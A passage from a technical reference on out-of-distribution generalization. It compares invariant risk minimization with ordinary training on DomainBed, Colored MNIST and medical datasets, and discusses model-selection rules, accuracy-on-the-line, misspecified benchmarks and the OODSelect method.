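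Poor training seems the more likely cause in the three constant rows too, though these are harder to judge. With a light penalty, IRM is nearly the same as ERM, so a search that included light penalties and selected by ID accuracy should have found something better than a constant. The other possibility is that every useful feature in a task is unstable, which would leave a strictly invariant predictor with nothing to use and make the loss of accuracy unavoidable. In either case, the constant predictors were no more robust. On income, the constant predictor's accuracy fell by 7.7 points in the new environment, while the ordinary network's fell by only 1.5.

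### Deciding from the new inputs

Always using an unstable feature and never using it are not the only options. Zuo and Wang propose environment-adaptive covariate selection, which makes the choice separately for each new environment and needs no labels from it. The method has three steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Learn from the training environments which set predicts best, given a summary of the inputs there, such as their variances and correlations.
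3. Compute the same summary from the unlabelled inputs of the new environment and use the predictor that the rule selects.

Their simulated example from the start of this reference, with a hidden cause $C_1$, a recorded cause $C_2$ and the indirect measurement $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, shows what such a summary can reveal. The following values are calculated from their equations for predictors fitted before the change. Added noise has a standard deviation of 2:

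| Change in the new environment | Mean of $X$ | Variance of $X$ | Correlation of $X$ and $C_2$ | Error without $X$ | Error with $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | −0.58 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise added to $C_2$ | 0 | 7 | −0.85 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise added to $X$ | 0 | 7 | −0.38 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $C_1$ shifts by 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.58 | 6 | 2.5 |
| $X$ itself shifts by 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.58 | 2 | 2.5 |

Noise in $C_2$ and noise in $X$ raise the variance of $X$ equally, but only noise in $X$ makes it harmful. The correlation distinguishes the two cases. In the last two rows, however, the inputs look identical, even though using $X$ helps greatly in one case and hurts in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the inputs is enough when a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in its substitute affect the inputs in the same way. The method also needs training environments in which the feature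 was sometimes misleading, since otherwise it cannot learn when to drop the feature.

Stable feature boosting, the method from the coloured digits, relearns how the unstable feature relates to the label in each new environment. Zuo and Wang's method changes only which features the predictor uses. In their simulations, when many features needed no adjustment or the training environments did not cover the kinds of shift in the test data, this restriction worked better than letting every coefficient vary.

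The method predicted better than fixed selections, including causal and invariant ones, in simulations and in two applications. The gains were small in one of these applications, income prediction from census data. This would be expected from Nastl and Hardt's results, because choosing when to drop a feature helps little where the extra features rarely make predictions worse.

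## Image benchmarks where ordinary training often wins both columns

In the census and health tables, models that used all features were the most accurate both in and out of distribution. Image researchers had found a similar pattern several years earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with carefully tuned ERM, and none clearly outperformed it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also worked on the original IRM paper.

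### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's software, DomainBed, covers seven image collections, each with several environments. Two are versions of MNIST. The others include PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object), VLCS (four combined photo collections) and Terra Incognita (wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations). In each experiment, they held out one environment for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings per method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

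A search like this needs a rule for choosing the final model, and they compared three:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which is selection by ID accuracy.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains with each training environment left out in turn, averages the accuracies on the omitted environments, and retrains the best setting on all of them.
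- **Test-domain validation** is oracle selection. DomainBed limits it to the final versions of 20 models, so nobody can stop training at the moment when test accuracy peaks.

Average OOD accuracies over the seven collections were:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
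| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

Averaged across the seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than a point under any model-selection rule. IRM's small lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it was 11.7 points ahead. It trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong performance to a larger network than earlier studies had used, careful tuning and data augmentation. On every dataset except the two MNIST ones, they randomly cropped and flipped the training images, changed their colours and turned a tenth of them grey. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network that keeps seeing altered colours is less likely to rely on colour. Augmentation had therefore already reduced the ERM baseline's reliance on some features chosen by hand.

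They also point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment probably changes only the images, not the relation between image and label. That is close to pure covariate shift, where there is no theoretical reason to expect a gain from invariance.

### Colored MNIST under each rule

The Colored MNIST results show how much depends on the selection rule. Each column hides the environment with the given agreement rate:

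| Selection rule | Method | 0.9 hidden | 0.8 hidden | 0.1 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

With the reversed environment held out, IRM scores 65.2% under oracle selection and 10.1% under training-domain validation. Both results come from the same random search, so the search did produce networks that classify mostly by shape, but training-domain validation did not select them.

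Selection by ID accuracy favours models that follow colour, because following colour scores 10 points more than following shape on the validation data. If the 70,000 digits are split evenly between the three environments, the validation set has about 9,300 images and a standard error of 0.4 points, so the difference is far larger than the sampling error. Selecting this way amounts to a second round of ERM, because it favours models that use the spurious feature, even though the penalty may steer training away from it.

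Leave-one-domain-out validation fails differently. Suppose the environment with rate 0.9 is hidden, so the training environments have rates 0.8 and 0.1. A network trained only on the first learns the usual meaning of colour and scores about 10% on the second, while one trained only on the second learns the reversed meaning and scores about 20% on the first. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so the method favours settings under which training fails. That would explain why so many published accuracies in the first two columns are close to 50%.

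Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that nobody should compare oracle results with baselines tuned differently. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual protocol may still leak information about the test data.

DomainBed's scores are also out of date, since newer methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data and score far higher. But Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, find it unclear whether the training methods themselves have improved.

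### Accuracy on the line

DomainBed's main tables list only OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured both ID and OOD accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For many pairs of datasets, OOD accuracy rose very regularly with ID accuracy across models.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the trend is

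$$\text{probit}(A_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\text{probit}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have 78% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% would have 87%. All models lose accuracy in the new environment, but their ranking stays the same.

The share of variance that the line explained ($R^2$) was:

| Training data | Test data | Models | $R^2$ |
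|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

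On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind only moved it along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy. If this held everywhere, the best way to raise OOD accuracy would be to raise ID accuracy, and an invariant predictor that gives up ID accuracy would be unlikely to improve OOD accuracy.

However, the line describes only the models people have trained. More data or a better network helps a model recognise both stable and unstable features, which tends to raise both accuracies. Relying less on an unstable feature can lower ID accuracy while raising OOD accuracy. Most of the variation among these models probably came from differences in data and networks, and it could hide such a trade-off. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising ID accuracy is the best way to raise OOD accuracy.

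The clearest exception they found is Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95% at a hospital outside the training data.

### Inverse relations in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new random seeds for one to ten passes through the data (epochs), which gave 1,000 ERM classifiers.

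They then repeated the retraining with a method that makes classifiers differ from each other. It trains 24 last layers $g_1, \dots, g_{24}$ at once on the same features $h$ and adds a diversity term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

Each gradient shows which features a classifier responds to. The sum is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so minimising it pushes them towards different ones.

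For nearly all ten networks, the ERM classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, though their ID accuracies differed very little. The 24,000 diverse classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy and made the pattern obvious. In some of the plots, both accuracies rise together up to a point, after which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy continues to rise.

Earlier studies could miss this downward trend for several reasons. The ten networks differ greatly in OOD accuracy, so pooling them hides the trend within each one. Teney and colleagues demonstrate this by plotting only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points form a vertical line, as a large earlier study had reported. Comparing many architectures does not necessarily help, because different architectures often learn similar features.

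Selecting models by ID accuracy can completely hide a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, found that all reached 98–99%, and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy. A correlation would be very hard to detect over such a narrow range of ID accuracies.

Teney and colleagues also tested five further datasets without the diversity method, and in four of them found that in-distribution and OOD accuracy were inversely related to some extent. The trade-off was clear for research papers sorted by subject, with later years as the test data, and for Waterbirds, an artificial dataset where the link between birds and backgrounds reverses. It was weaker for news comments, and for yearbook portraits it appeared only among the best models. For hospital readmission, the two accuracies mostly rose together. Two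 of these cases use worst-group accuracy as the OOD measure, so part of the trade-off is between accuracy on different kinds of example, as with the toxicity groups in WILDS.

These experiments show a trade-off among the models tested, but do not show that it is unavoidable. Teney and colleagues mention that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, have higher in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy than any of the classifiers they tested.

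### Test sets that barely punish the spurious feature

ERM does very well in most benchmark tables, even though unstable features may be common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the test sets. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make the spurious features harmful, so that a model using every correlation in the training data still does best.

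Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of these images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead. If the test hospital also X-rays most patients after inserting the tube, the model will do well there, but it will fail on patients who have not been diagnosed yet, for whom the prediction matters most.

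The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states such a condition in words: the correlation between non-causal features and the label must either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio in the test data.

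A small example, calculated here, shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature equals the label plus normal noise of variance 1. A spurious feature equals $m$ times the label plus independent normal noise of variance $v$, with $m = v = 1$ in training. The best classifier on the training data then adds the two features and checks the sign. With $F$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the accuracies are

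$$A_{\text{ERM}} = F\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right), \qquad A_{\text{inv}} = F(1) = 84.1\%.$$

The invariant classifier is better when $m < \sqrt{1+v} - 1$.

| Test environment | $m$ | $v$ | ERM | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 1 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Weaker link | 0.7 | 1 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| Break-even, weaker link | 0.41 | 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| No link | 0 | 1 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
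| Reversed link | −1 | 1 | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Break-even, more noise | 1 | 3 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Much more noise | 1 | 8 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

The invariant classifier always does better out of distribution when the link between the spurious feature and the label reverses. If the link doesn't reverse, it has to lose more than half its strength, or the noise variance has to triple, for the invariant classifier to win. When the link drops from 1 to 0.7 on the test set, the spurious correlation has shifted, but ERM is still more accurate both in and out of distribution.

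Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. Colored MNIST is well specified by construction when the reversed environment is held out for testing, but not when either of the other two environments is held out. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break correlations that usually hold.

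Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test for misspecification because it depends on which models researchers train. On Camelyon17, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is weak in Miller and colleagues' plots, inverse in Teney and colleagues', and strongly positive in a third study, described below. Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on what it is used for. A benchmark with mild shifts is a poor test of reliance on spurious features, but ERM's lead on it is a useful result if the shifts in deployment are equally mild.

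### OODSelect and the examples behind the average

Salaudeen and a different group of co-authors offer a second explanation, which is compatible with the first. An OOD test set can mix examples on which better ID models do better with examples on which they do worse, and the average may show only the first kind. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%:

| OOD examples | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
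|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, 60% of the set | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Second kind, 40% of the set | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| All | 66 | 70 | 74 |

Models with higher ID accuracy also have higher overall accuracy, but they do worse on two fifths of the examples. The same reversal occurs on the conflicting comments in the toxicity experiment, although there the researchers knew which comments conflicted.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples without knowing the spurious feature. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

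1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data, and record each model's ID accuracy.
2. Record for every model $i$ and every OOD example $j$ whether the prediction is correct ($Z_{ij} = 1$) or not ($Z_{ij} = 0$).
3. Give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model $i$ on the selection is then the weighted average of its row $Z_{i1}, Z_{i2}, \dots$
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selection as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the sum of the weights near a chosen size $S$.

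In symbols, with both accuracies on the probit scale, the last step is

$$\min_{s}\; \text{corr}\big(A_{\text{ID}},\, A^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \textstyle\sum_j s_j\big)^2.$$

For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few very poor models cannot dominate it. The percentages were calculated for this report from the published sizes.

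| Test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| News comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
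| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray models were trained on four collections, separate from the Boston test images, to distinguish X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one. On a subset of 30,000 Boston images, 42% of the test set, the correlation was −0.99. On 55,000 images it was weaker, at −0.46, although a figure in the same paper gives −0.60.

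Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That holds for the X-rays, but the sign of the correlation flips in the table's rows for hospital 5 and the sketches. The inverse relation in those two rows therefore seems to come from a minority of unusual models.

### Does the search find what it was told to find?

An algorithm that searches tens of thousands of examples for a negative correlation might find one by luck. If errors were random, the weaker models would get some examples right by chance, and collecting those examples would produce a negative correlation.

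Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models. They choose the examples with 60% of the models, tune the search with another 20%, and report correlations for the remaining 20%. Lucky guesses by the first group would not recur in the last. The inverse relation also held, though more weakly, when these two groups came from different architecture families. Random subsets of examples kept a strongly positive correlation at almost every size, and the selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

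Because the split is across models and not images, it shows that new models fail on the same images but doesn't test the finding on new ones. Such a test would require a description of what the selected images have in common. In the X-ray subset, one category of abnormality around the lungs was somewhat more common than in the full set (68% against 61%), and sex and race also differed. For the photographs, captions from a vision-language model led to descriptions such as "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are not reliable.

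Wrong labels are another possible explanation. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 90% of the time matches a wrong label 10% of the time, while a model that is right 70% of the time matches it 30% of the time. The better model therefore scores lower on mislabelled examples without relying on anything spurious. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that most models got wrong, and usually found correlations near zero. The check is weakened by the fact that no correlation can appear on examples that every model gets wrong.

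Another of their results is stronger evidence against wrong labels. They tested vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks, and those with higher ID accuracy also did better on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, the better models should have done worse on these examples too. For X-rays and tissue images this is only weak evidence, since these models may be close to guessing.

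The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Correlation measures how consistently one accuracy falls as the other rises, but not by how much. In the example with three models, if we add to the second kind an equal number of examples that every model gets right, the accuracies become 80%, 77.5% and 75%. The relation is still perfectly inverse, but only half of the subset contributes to it. The search can fill a large subset with such neutral examples.

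According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another. A correlation of −0.46 on 77% of the images supports only the milder claim that better in-distribution models tended to be less accurate over that subset as a whole, perhaps by a small margin and because of a minority of those images.

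Whether invariant training would help on these subsets also remains an open question. The models differed in architecture, pretraining and settings, but Salaudeen and colleagues list no invariance method among them. Measuring IRM's accuracy on the X-ray subset would test this much more directly than the correlation does.

### When the training environments do the work of the penalty

The training data, as well as the test data, can remove the trade-off. When training environments differ greatly, ERM itself can come close to an invariant predictor.

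The linear regression with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ shows how. Keep $\sigma^2 = 10$ in two equally large training environments, and let the noise variance of $X_2$ be 1 in the first and $V$ in the second. ERM on the pooled data gives $X_2$ the weight $10/(10 + \bar v)$, where $\bar v = (1+V)/2$ is the average noise variance, and gives $X_1$ the rest:

| $V$ | ERM's weight on $X_2$ | ERM's ID error | Invariant rule's ID error | ID cost |
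|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 | 9.09 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 8.35 | 10 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.80 | 10 | 0.20 |

When $X_2$ is useless in one of the environments, relying on it produces large errors there, so ERM learns to avoid it without any penalty term. ERM then gives up nearly as much ID accuracy as the invariant rule does, and the two methods would have similar ID and OOD accuracy.

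Similarly, in Colored MNIST, the most accurate classifier uses shape whenever colour agrees with the label in between 25% and 75% of the pooled training data, as it does in DomainBed's first two columns for that dataset.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the usual three and holds out each of the four in turn. When the agreement rate in the added environment was 0.7, the worst accuracy remained far below the median. When the rate was 0.2, which mostly reverses colour, the accuracies in the four environments were much closer together.

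The difference comes from the pooled rates. When the environment with rate 0.1 is hidden, the other three average 0.8 in the first case, which favours colour, and 0.63 in the second, which favours shape. With the added rate of 0.2, the pooled rate stays between 0.37 and 0.63 no matter which environment is hidden.

A small reversed environment is enough. If the original training data have an average rate of 0.85 and a share $r$ of them is replaced with images from the reversed environment, the pooled rate is $0.85 - 0.75r$. This falls below 0.75 when $r$ exceeds about 13%, and above that share even selection by ID accuracy favours the classifier that follows shape.
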